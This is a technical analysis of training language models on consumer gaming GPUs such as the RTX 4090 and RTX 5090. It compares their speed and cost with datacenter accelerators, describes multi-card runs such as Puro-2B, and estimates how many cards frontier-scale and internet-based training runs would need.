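González and colleagues also ran the same training step on an A40, which has twice the RTX 4090's memory and only 10% lower peak BF16 throughput. The A40 took 608 milliseconds and the RTX 4090 took 308, so the gaming card was 1.97 times as fast. They attribute the difference to the RTX 4090's 45% higher memory bandwidth and its larger on-die cache, which can hold more intermediate results (72 MB, compared with 6 MB on the A40). The A40's extra memory made no difference because the job needed only about 15 GB.

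The result shows that peak rates can overstate or understate a gaming card's relative speed. But the A40 is an older server card with GDDR memory and a graphics die, so the comparison is weak evidence about the A100 or H100.

### High utilization and the H100

MFU measures a card's speed against its own peak, so a slow card can have a high MFU. On the 7B model, the RTX 5060 Ti reached 70% and the RTX 4090 reached 61%, yet the RTX 4090 trained three times as fast. The RTX 5060 Ti has about a third of the arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth, so it spends more time computing each layer and can more easily overlap transfers with computation. Using FP8 similarly lowered the RTX 4090's MFU but made the card faster.

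In Schultheis and Alistarh's comparison of specifications, the H100 has 6 times the RTX 4090's BF16 speed, 3.3 times its memory and 14 times its link bandwidth, and costs 15 times as much ($30,000 compared with $2,000).

An RTX 4090 achieves about 117 TFLOP/s at an MFU of 71%, as in the BF16 run of the 7B model. An H100 would match that at an MFU of just 12%, and at 40% it would achieve 396 TFLOP/s, more than three times as much. Good software can bring the 4090 closer to its peak throughput, but that peak is a sixth of the H100's.

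### Cost per unit of work

Gaming cards do better on cost, but how much better depends heavily on the price. At Schultheis and Alistarh's prices, an RTX 4090 provides 2.5 times as much peak BF16 speed per dollar as an H100. Luo and colleagues put the RTX 5090's advantage over the H200 at 2.7 times. However, they compare the H200's public rental price of $4.00 an hour with their own RTX 5090 costs of $0.31 an hour, which cover hardware and electricity spread over five years. A rental company would also need to cover other expenses and make a profit.

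González and colleagues give rental prices of $0.33 an hour for an RTX 4090 and $2.89 for an H100. At equal model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the RTX 4090 does 1.46 times as much BF16 work per dollar. If it reached 71% MFU and the H100 reached 40%, it would do 2.6 times as much.

At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 offered about 3.2 times as much peak BF16 speed per dollar as a $30,000 H100. In October 2026, US shops were asking $8,500 for the RTX 5090, and at that price the H100 offers new buyers about a third more speed per dollar. The two cards would offer equal speed per dollar if the RTX 5090 sold for about $6,350. These figures exclude electricity, which also favours the H100.

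### Jobs that suit one card

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, suits a single card well because it needs relatively little text. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 7B on school mathematics problems. This took about 30 minutes on an RTX 4090 and 90 minutes on an RTX 5060 Ti. The model's accuracy on test problems, without worked examples in the prompt, rose from 6% to about 36%.

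Even an 8 GB card can do some fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Only the added weights need gradients and optimizer averages, so training takes little more memory per original weight than storing it does. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) reports fine-tuning a 1.5B model this way on an RTX 4060. The fastest run processed 628 tokens per second, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens.

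One card can also train small language models from scratch. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 30 billion tokens for a 1.5B model. At LLMQ's speed of 20,000 tokens per second, an RTX 4090 would finish in about 17 days.

For larger models, training time becomes the limit long before memory does. A 7B model needs 140 billion tokens under the same rule, which would take the RTX 4090 a little over a year. A 14B model would take the RTX 4090 almost four and a half years, and it would take the RTX 3090 in Yuan and colleagues' test about 26 years. Developers often train on far more text than the rule suggests.

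## How gaming cards perform when many train together

A single RTX 4090 would need more than a year to train a 7-billion-parameter language model even on a modest amount of text, so developers divide the work among many cards. The cards must exchange data throughout the run, and gaming cards have slow links. How much this slows training depends largely on how the software divides the work. In the best-documented large run, up to 96 RTX 5090s ran at 59% to 73% of their peak rate.

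### What the cards have to exchange

In data parallelism, every card holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. The cards then average their gradients, so that they all make the same change to the weights. Without this step the copies would drift apart. The averaging operation is called an all-reduce. In its common ring form, each card passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbour, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give the amount of data as:

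Data sent per card = parameters × bytes per gradient × 2(d − 1) ÷ d

When eight cards train a model with 7 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients, each card sends 24.5 GB per update. The amount is the same whether the batch contains a thousand tokens or a million, so the exchange takes a smaller share of training time when batches are larger.

A full copy of a 7B model's training state takes about 112 GB, far more than a gaming card holds. Developers therefore often shard it, so each card stores only part of it. Sharding the optimizer's averages adds no traffic between cards, but if the weights are sharded too, each card has to collect every layer's weights from the others before using them.

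Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the cards, so each card does part of every large multiplication. The cards have to combine their partial results four times per layer. They usually cannot do other work in the meantime, because the next calculation needs the combined result.

Pipeline parallelism gives each card a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. A card sends its results only to the next stage, and gradients of the same size come back later. This produces little traffic, but later cards sit idle until the first data reaches them. If the software cuts the batch into M pieces and sends them through S equal stages, each card is idle for (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1) of the time. With eight stages, each card is idle 47% of the time with eight pieces and 10% with 64.

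The table compares the three methods for a 7B model with 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 16-bit numbers per token. It assumes eight cards, 500,000 tokens per update and links running at full speed.

| Method | Data each card sends per update | Time over PCIe 4.0 | Time over the H100's NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 24.5 GB | 0.8 s | 0.05 s |
| Tensor parallelism | 918 GB | 29 s | 2 s |
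| Pipeline parallelism | 8 GB | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |

Eight RTX 4090s would need about 23 seconds for the arithmetic, at the 2,700 tokens per second that one card achieves in BF16. Tensor parallelism would more than double that time, while the other two methods would add little.

Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models of 39 to 145 billion parameters that combined all three methods, with tensor parallelism producing more than 99% of the traffic. Communication also slows training in datacenters. In production data from a partner company that trained five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, communication took up to 20% of the training time for one model and up to 55% for another.

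### Slow links and disabled paths

Recent gaming cards lack NVLink, which handicaps them when many train together. The RTX 3090 supported it, but RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s in the same server can only communicate over PCIe. Published comparisons often double the apparent bandwidth gap with the H100 by comparing PCIe 4.0's 32 GB/s in one direction with the 900 GB/s that the H100's NVLink carries in both directions combined.

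| Link | One way | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0 (RTX 4090) | 32 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| PCIe 5.0 (RTX 5090) | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| NVLink on the A800 | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| NVLink on the H100 | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The second handicap is that Nvidia disables direct transfers between gaming cards over PCIe. The sending card has to copy its data into the computer's main memory, and the receiving card then copies it out. Luo and colleagues, who trained Puro-2B, concluded that the restriction appears to come from Nvidia's driver, not the hardware. They enabled direct transfers on their RTX 5090 servers with a modified version of Nvidia's open-source driver.

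Gaming cards also lack a direct path to the network. On datacenter accelerators, GPUDirect RDMA lets the network adapter read and write graphics memory without going through main memory. Luo and colleagues found that software also blocks this feature on gaming cards. They enabled it for their tests but withheld the details, citing Nvidia's licence.

| Test on RTX 5090s | Through main memory | Direct |
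|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one way | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Two cards, both directions | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

The last row shows the effect of the direct network path, and the other rows show the effect of direct transfers over PCIe. Direct PCIe transfers also cut latency from 14.3 microseconds to 0.4. Four-card setups gained more than eight-card setups because each server has two processors with four cards attached to each, and traffic between the two groups must cross the link between the processors. On some cheaper systems, heavy direct traffic can cause enough congestion that the route through main memory is faster.

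### The 2023 server benchmark

In early tests, groups of gaming cards looked almost useless for training large models. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared three servers, each with eight Nvidia GPUs. One had A800s (the A100 variant for China) with NVLink, one had RTX 4090s with PCIe 4.0, and one had RTX 3090s with NVLink.

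Zhang and colleagues tested the 7B version of Meta's Llama 2 on a server with A800 cards and one with RTX 4090s. With one short text per card and the same memory-saving method on both servers, the A800s were between 4 and 42 times as fast. With the largest batches that fitted, the best speeds without 4-bit compression were 27,937 tokens per second for the A800s and 3,595 for the RTX 4090s, a ratio of about eight. These gaps are smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues gave in their conclusion, where they put the A800 server at more than 50 times the speed of the gaming servers except when the software compressed the weights to 4 bits.

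Slow links explain only part of the 42-fold gap. In that test, the software sharded the weights, gradients and optimizer averages, and the RTX 4090 server processed 129 tokens per second. At that rate, one update on eight texts of 350 tokens each took about 22 seconds. Moving the weights and gradients at full PCIe speed would have taken little more than one second. The software was therefore using the links very poorly or losing time elsewhere, perhaps because the cards' memory was almost full.

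The gaming servers did much better with 4-bit compression, which reduces memory use and traffic. With eight cards instead of one, the RTX 4090s reached 90.8% of the ideal speed-up and the RTX 3090s reached 85.9%. NVLink improved the RTX 3090s' scaling by about 10%, but the RTX 4090s, which didn't use it, still scaled better. Zhang and colleagues warned that such strong compression can stop a model from learning properly.

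### Software written for slow links

LLMQ, Schultheis and Alistarh's training program for gaming cards, shows that much of the lost speed was avoidable. On four RTX 4090s, it trained a 7B model at 10,900 tokens per second in BF16. That is three times the best speed the eight-card server reached in 2023 without 4-bit compression. The ratio is approximate because the models and text lengths differed.

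Much of the improvement came from changing how the cards send data. Nvidia's standard communication library uses some of the GPU's processors to move data, and on these cards it left much of the PCIe link's capacity unused. LLMQ instead uses the GPU's copy engines, separate circuits that transfer data while the processors continue with the next layer. For a 14B model in FP8, this raised the speed of four RTX 4090s from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On four L40S server cards, which can exchange data directly, it made almost no difference (9,500 compared with 9,900).

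Since the weights have to pass through main memory anyway, LLMQ also leaves a copy there. The cards can then read the weights again for the backward pass without sending them a second time.

| Model | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20,000 tokens/s | 71,000 tokens/s (60% MFU) | 81,000 tokens/s (31%) |
| 7B | 4,300 | 16,500 (58%) | 21,000 (34%) |
| 14B | 2,000 | 7,800 (54%) | 10,000 (31%) |
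| 32B | – | 3,400 (51%) | 4,200 (29%) |

All these figures are for FP8. On the 7B and 14B models, four RTX 4090s were 3.8 to 3.9 times as fast as one, so the links between cards slowed training very little. On the 32B model, the RTX 4090s reached a much larger share of their peak rate than the L40S cards, although the L40S cards were 24% faster. Heat or power limits held the L40S cards back, as in the single-card test, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the links.

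Schultheis and Alistarh also used the four cards to train a 1.5B model on 30 billion tokens, which takes about five days at the measured speed. They estimate that 200 billion tokens would take about five weeks.

### Eight RTX 4090s against eight A800s

Another group at Tsinghua University, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), tackled the idle time in pipeline parallelism in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*. They point out that existing programs tie each stage to one card. The last stage contains the large output layer, which scores every possible next token, so the other cards often have to wait for it, and idle time can reach 30%.

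The RoundPipe program stores the model in main memory and sends each stage to the next card in turn. Because any card can run any stage, the software can divide the layers into stages that take roughly equal time. For example, it can group three layers into one forward stage but put only one layer in each stage of the slower backward pass. The computer's main processor updates the weights while the cards begin the next batch, so the cards work with weights that are one update out of date. Earlier studies found that this did not harm training.

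The group tested RoundPipe by fine-tuning models on a server with eight RTX 4090s. For models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing program on the same server. A version that waited for each weight update was 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast, so the out-of-date weights account for only part of the gain.

The RTX 4090s also ran at least 76% as fast as eight A800s running the best existing software. The gaming server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16. At 76% of the speed and 28% of the hourly price, the gaming server processes each token for 37% of the cost.

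That comparison pairs new software on the gaming cards with older software on the A800s. RoundPipe also ran on the A800s, where it was up to 1.47 times as fast as the existing programs. If its largest gain there came on the model where the RTX 4090s did worst, the gaming server would have 52% of the A800 server's speed with the same software, and each token would still cost 55% as much as on the A800 server.

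RoundPipe needs at least 161 GB of main memory for an 8B model and 653 GB for a 32B model. With LoRA, it fine-tuned a 235B model on the RTX 4090s. Luo, Gao and colleagues measured speed over ten updates on a single server and did not train a model from scratch. They describe ways to connect several servers but do not report testing them.

### The Puro-2B run

Puro-2B is stronger evidence because it is a complete model, trained from scratch on gaming cards in several servers. Luo and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory, published it in August 2026 as a recipe for research groups that cannot afford datacenter accelerators. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The run began on 24 RTX 5090s and continued on 96 after Yanfu Investments provided more computing power.

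| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| GPU-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 |
| Typical speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s |
| Effective MFU | 73% | 59% |
| Stated cost | $1,840 | $5,050 |

In total, the run took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours, for a stated cost of about $6,900.

The cards did 72% of the operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16, so the MFU depends on a weighted peak rate:

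Effective peak = 1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 419 + 0.28 ÷ 209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s

The first phase, which used 24 cards, reached 238 TFLOP/s, or 73% of this. Luo and colleagues give the percentage only for that phase, but the same calculation yields 59% for 96 cards. Using four times as many cards made training about 3.2 times as fast.

Each server had eight cards and one network adapter with two 200-gigabit ports, connected to an InfiniBand switch. The adapter can carry 50 GB/s in each direction, or about 6 GB/s per card when all eight use it at once. To limit traffic, the team combined data and pipeline parallelism and avoided tensor parallelism. The first phase used two pipeline stages, with 18 of the model's layers in the first and 10 in the second. The second had fewer because it also contained the output layer, which requires as much arithmetic as several ordinary layers. For 96 cards, the team switched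 to four stages.

Large batches also helped. Each update covered 6.3 million tokens and took about 13 seconds on 24 cards. With plain data parallelism and 16-bit gradients, each card would send 7.7 GB per update. At the measured 19.9 GB/s, that takes about 0.4 seconds, or 3% of the update time. Without the direct network path, it would take about 0.9 seconds, or 7%. The team's changes to Nvidia's software helped, but a similar run would probably be practical without them. Luo and colleagues state that the recipe also works with Nvidia's standard driver, at lower network speed.

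On 96 cards, an update took about 4 seconds, but each card still had to exchange about the same amount of data. If that exchange still took 0.4 seconds, it would be 10% of the total. Luo and colleagues also attribute part of the lower utilization to gradient exchange taking up a larger share of each update.

The resulting model was competitive for its size. It averaged 57.8% across 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Two slightly smaller models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 55.1% and 60.7%. A version of Puro-2B trained on half as much text in the second phase cost about $4,400 and scored 55.5%.

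### What the $6,900 covers

The stated cost is GPU-hours multiplied by about $0.31. Luo and colleagues used the same hourly rate to compare the RTX 5090 with other GPUs, whose prices they took from a public rental site on 16 August 2026. The last two columns show how many quintillion (10¹⁸) operations a dollar buys at the chip's peak rate.

| GPU | Price per hour | BF16 operations per dollar | FP8 operations per dollar |
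|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.79 | 0.63 | – |
| H200 | $4.00 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.89 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.31 | 2.43 | 4.87 |

At these prices and the same utilization, renting H200s for the Puro-2B run would have cost about $19,000.

The comparison favours the RTX 5090 because only its price is an owner's cost spread over five years. Luo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's licence has prevented a broad public rental market for the card, though some private providers charge similar rates. González and colleagues used a rental price of $0.33 an hour for the RTX 4090. Adjusting that for the RTX 5090's higher speed gives about $0.42 an hour, which would put the Puro-2B run at about $9,400.

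The total covers only the final run. It leaves out salaries, data preparation, evaluation, failed runs and the smaller experiments used to choose the training text and settings. It also excludes storage and networking, although the run depended on a fast network. Someone following the published recipe could skip much of the experimental work, but a group developing its own model would have to pay for it.

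### The cost at late-2026 prices

The US price of an RTX 5090 rose from $5,090 in September, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026), to $8,500 in October, soon after the paper appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* later reported third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500. In Germany, the cheapest card cost over €5,200 in September, about 2.5 times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). The German site Hardwareluxx has also reported prices falling again.

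Luo and colleagues do not state what they paid for each card. If they paid the launch price of $1,999, a buyer at $8,500 would pay $6,501 more. Spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, that adds about $0.15 to the hourly cost:

$6,900 + (22,514 hours × $0.148) ≈ $10,200

The result also depends on how long the cards stay in use. The table includes a three-year lifetime, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and each card drawing its full 575 watts.

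| Price of an RTX 5090 | Run cost with five years of use | Run cost with three years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $6,900 | $10,600 |
| $5,090 | $8,500 | $13,300 |
| $8,500 | $10,200 | $16,200 |

The increases for the higher card prices are probably too large. At the original rate, each card costs about $13,400 over five years, and electricity would account for only about $2,500 of that, so the team probably paid well over the launch price or included other equipment in the rate. On the other hand, every figure in the table assumes that the cards are always busy. If they sat idle half the time, the hardware cost per hour of training would double.

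All these estimates are below the $19,000 for rented H200s, but gaming cards compare less well with datacenter accelerators that the user owns. A $30,000 H100 offers more speed per dollar than an $8,500 RTX 5090 even before electricity, and five years of electricity at the same rate widen the gap. With that electricity included and servers left out, a dollar buys 4.7 quintillion BF16 operations at the H100's peak rate and 3.0 quintillion at the RTX 5090's. The RTX 5090's figure rises to 4.3 quintillion if the card is bought for $5,090, still slightly below the H100's, and to 7.3 quintillion at the launch price.

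Luo and colleagues note that policy and cost had put Nvidia's newer datacenter accelerators, such as the H100, out of reach for many Chinese laboratories.

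## How large a training run gaming cards could support

The speed of the Puro-2B run gives an estimate of how many gaming cards a larger run would need. Training the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. The run used 22,514 GPU-hours, so each RTX 5090 averaged 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, one card would complete about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 620 cards to finish in that time.

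Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 310,000 cards. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers may already have done larger runs without disclosing their size. The last row of the table applies one year of this growth to the Grok 4 figure.

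| Training compute | RTX 5090s needed for 90 days | Power drawn by the cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10²² FLOP (Puro-2B) | 10 | 6 kW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 620 | 360 kW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,200 | 3.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 62,000 | 36 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 310,000 | 178 MW |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.55 million | 890 MW |

A run twice as long would need half as many cards. The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is fairly safe, since it is only about six times the number of cards Luo and colleagues used. The estimate for Grok 4 is more than 3,000 times that number, and it assumes each card would work as fast as it does in a small cluster training a small model.

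### Why the larger estimates are optimistic

A frontier model is far too big to fit on one 32 GB card. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would take 33 TB, enough to fill about 1,020 RTX 5090s before they stored any activations. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, needs even more memory for the same arithmetic.

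With about 1,020 cards per copy, 310,000 cards could hold roughly 300 copies of the model. Each copy would process part of every batch, but batches can usefully grow only until additional text does little to improve each update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the batch size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as 63 million tokens. Divided among 300 copies, that is 210,000 tokens each, or about 51 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

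That is too few to keep a long pipeline busy. If each copy used 100 stages of about ten cards and sent one sequence through at a time, the simple pipeline formula gives:

Idle time = 99 ÷ (51 + 99) = 66%

Adding more copies would make this worse, since each would receive fewer sequences. Larger batches or better scheduling could recover some of the lost time. Keeping part of the model in main memory could also help, because each copy would need fewer cards. Datacenters eventually face similar limits. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will constrain runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP unless developers can increase batch sizes aggressively. Gaming cards would reach such limits sooner because the same run needs more of them.

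Traffic between servers is harder to estimate. Each card would hold about 2 billion parameters and send about 8 GB of gradients per update, which would take 0.4 seconds at the speed Luo and colleagues measured between three servers. An update would take about 12 seconds at full speed, so the gradient exchange would be manageable if the network performed as well with 39,000 servers. The cards within each stage would also have to share the work of its layers. This is somewhat easier for larger models, because widening a layer increases the arithmetic faster than the traffic.

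In the Puro-2B run, speed per card fell by 19% when the team went from 24 to 96 cards. As a rough extrapolation, if every further fourfold increase reduced it by another 19%, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 960 cards and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 1.5 million. These card counts are probably too high, because the team divided the same model and batch among more cards, whereas a larger model would give each card more work.

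Failures would also become frequent. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's Llama 3 405B run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 620 gaming cards would have one interruption every three or four days, but 310,000 would have one about every ten minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole run for five minutes, the larger run would lose about half its time. The software would therefore have to keep running when individual cards failed. Converted cards might fail more often than H100s.

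Power is less of an obstacle than it may seem. At 575 watts each, 310,000 cards would draw 178 MW, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis at 350 MW as first built, about twice as much. H100s with the same combined peak BF16 rate as the cards would draw about 46 MW.

### Two ways to count H100-equivalents

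Analysts often express a stock of mixed chips as the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. For gaming cards, the result depends on the measure:

By dense BF16 rate: 989.5 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 4.7 RTX 5090s per H100

By TPP: 15,832 ÷ 6,704 ≈ 2.4 RTX 5090s per H100

310,000 RTX 5090s are equivalent to 66,000 H100s by BF16 throughput, or 131,000 by TPP. The BF16 figure is the better guide to training because TPP counts the faster mode with 16-bit totals. The TPP figure is an upper estimate that matches the export rules.

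Both ratios could change. According to Luo and colleagues, the RTX 5090 can perform 1,676 trillion dense operations per second in a 4-bit format that the H100 does not support. If developers could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, about 1.2 RTX 5090s would match an H100 using its fastest format, FP8. When both chips use FP8 with 32-bit totals, it again takes 4.7 RTX 5090s to match an H100.

### The world's stock of high-end gaming cards

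Nobody publishes a count of RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, but sales data can set rough bounds. The analyst firm Jon Peddie Research counts shipments of graphics boards at all prices. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* reports the firm's count for the first quarter of 2025 as 9.2 million, and the 27% increase puts the second quarter at about 11.7 million. The firm counted 12.0 million in the third quarter and, according to GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*, 11.5 million in the fourth.

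Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports shipments of 12.5 million boards in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 11.4 million in the first. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports a fall to 11.2 million in the third. Shipments over the seven quarters since Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 total about 79.5 million.

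The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card for the nine quarters before that. TechPowerUp reports shipments of 8.7 million and 9.5 million boards for the first two quarters of 2024. If 9 million shipped in each of the nine quarters, that adds 81 million boards.

The average price of a graphics board limits how many can have been top models. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, values the 12.0 million boards of the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. If the top cards cost $2,000 and all the others averaged $400, the top cards would be about 21% of the total. The real share must be much lower, because many other cards cost well over $400 and the RTX 5090 often sold for more than its list price.

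The table applies three possible shares to both periods and counts the top cards as RTX 4090s in the earlier period and RTX 5090s in the later one. The 2% and 5% shares are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that every card still works.

| Top cards' share of boards sold | Number of cards | H100-equivalents by BF16 rate | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2 million | 0.6 million | 1.2 million |
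| 5% | 8 million | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| 20% (ceiling) | 32 million | 6.1 million | 12 million |

Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a stock of about 41 million by late 2026. With a 5% share, the world's high-end gaming cards would together equal about 4% to 7% of that stock. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

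The stock is small compared with the AI industry's but large compared with what a single training run needs. If the share is 5%, buyers would own about 4 million RTX 5090s, and 310,000 cards would be 8% of them. If it is 2%, 310,000 would be about 20%. Buying that many without pushing up prices would be difficult in either case, but buying 620 would have almost no effect on prices.

### Training over the internet

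Most of these cards are in homes and can exchange data only over ordinary internet connections, which are far too slow for standard data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging DeepSeek-V3's gradients at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 8 days per update. The model needed some 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

Developers have reduced this traffic by making computers communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant holds a full copy of the model, trains it separately for up to 500 steps, and then shares only the accumulated change. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the training. According to Epoch AI, using eight participants instead of one is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute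 as a single cluster.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who could join and leave freely, combined this approach with heavy compression. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits, and kept the rest to add to later changes (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Participants trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a datacenter on almost twice as much text.

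But each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 datacenter accelerators. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full copy of the training state takes 1.15 TB, equal to the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Someone with a single gaming card therefore can't train large models using methods that require a full copy.

*Agora* describes a way around this. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B into seven pipeline stages, so each computer held only one. An ordinary pipeline would have sent about 671 megabits between stages for each text sequence, which takes over three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The team designed the model so that the computers could send about a hundredth as much and reconstruct the rest exactly. Computers holding the same stage averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 updates while training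 continued.

The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. In total, 330 outside computers took part, with about 60 connected at a time, and the run recovered even when many left at once. Of these computers, 55% had RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s, and the rest had server or workstation cards.

Pluralis also supplied its own computers, including all those for the first and last stages. Those two stages made up 30% of the pooled peak arithmetic rate, which works out to 504 TFLOP/s per computer and matches the rate of an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. The run therefore shows that gaming cards can contribute to training over the internet, but not that they can do all of it.

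It was also less efficient than a local cluster. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak BF16 arithmetic as a comparison run on H100s, and its MFU was 24%. At the Puro-2B rate, about 43 RTX 5090s in one place could have done the same amount of arithmetic in 40 days, although Puro-2B benefited from using mostly FP8.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
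| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (internet) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | About 60 outside computers at a time, plus Pluralis's own |
| Puro-2B (one cluster) | 2 billion | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 96 RTX 5090s |

Other researchers aim to reduce the memory each participant needs. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 separate L40S server cards connected over the internet, where no card had to update the whole model.

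Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 but were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs in datacenters. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch considered this unlikely because the projects would have to attract so much hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

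Covenant-72B did not close the gap, since it used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Pluralis-8B used about one sixteen-thousandth.

### Scattered cards and gathered cards

One view is that gaming cards are negligible for frontier training. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient datacenters, and it doubts that smaller projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise treats decentralized training as a future policy problem. The evidence supports this view for cards that stay in their owners' homes. A 90-day run on the scale of Grok 4 needs 26 times Folding@home's peak throughput, and most owners would have to leave their computers on and pay for the electricity.

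The opposing view is that a determined state or company could buy the cards, put them in a few buildings and connect them with fast networks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by volunteers over the internet from training by large companies across several datacenters, and such a buyer would be closer to the second. At the October 2026 price of $8,500 each, 310,000 RTX 5090s would cost $2.6 billion before servers and networking. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon datacenter in New Carlisle at $35 billion, though that site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

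The buyer could also divide the cards among several sites. With twenty sites, each would have 15,500 cards drawing about 9 MW. Epoch AI estimates that training across twenty sites that communicate infrequently would take about 1.8 times as much compute as training on a single cluster. The buyer would then need about 550,000 cards in total.

For runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the second view is clearly right. A few hundred cards would be enough and would cost about $5 million at October prices, and Luo and colleagues have shown that most of the necessary methods work. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP also seems within reach of a well-funded company, although nobody has published a test with thousands of gaming cards.

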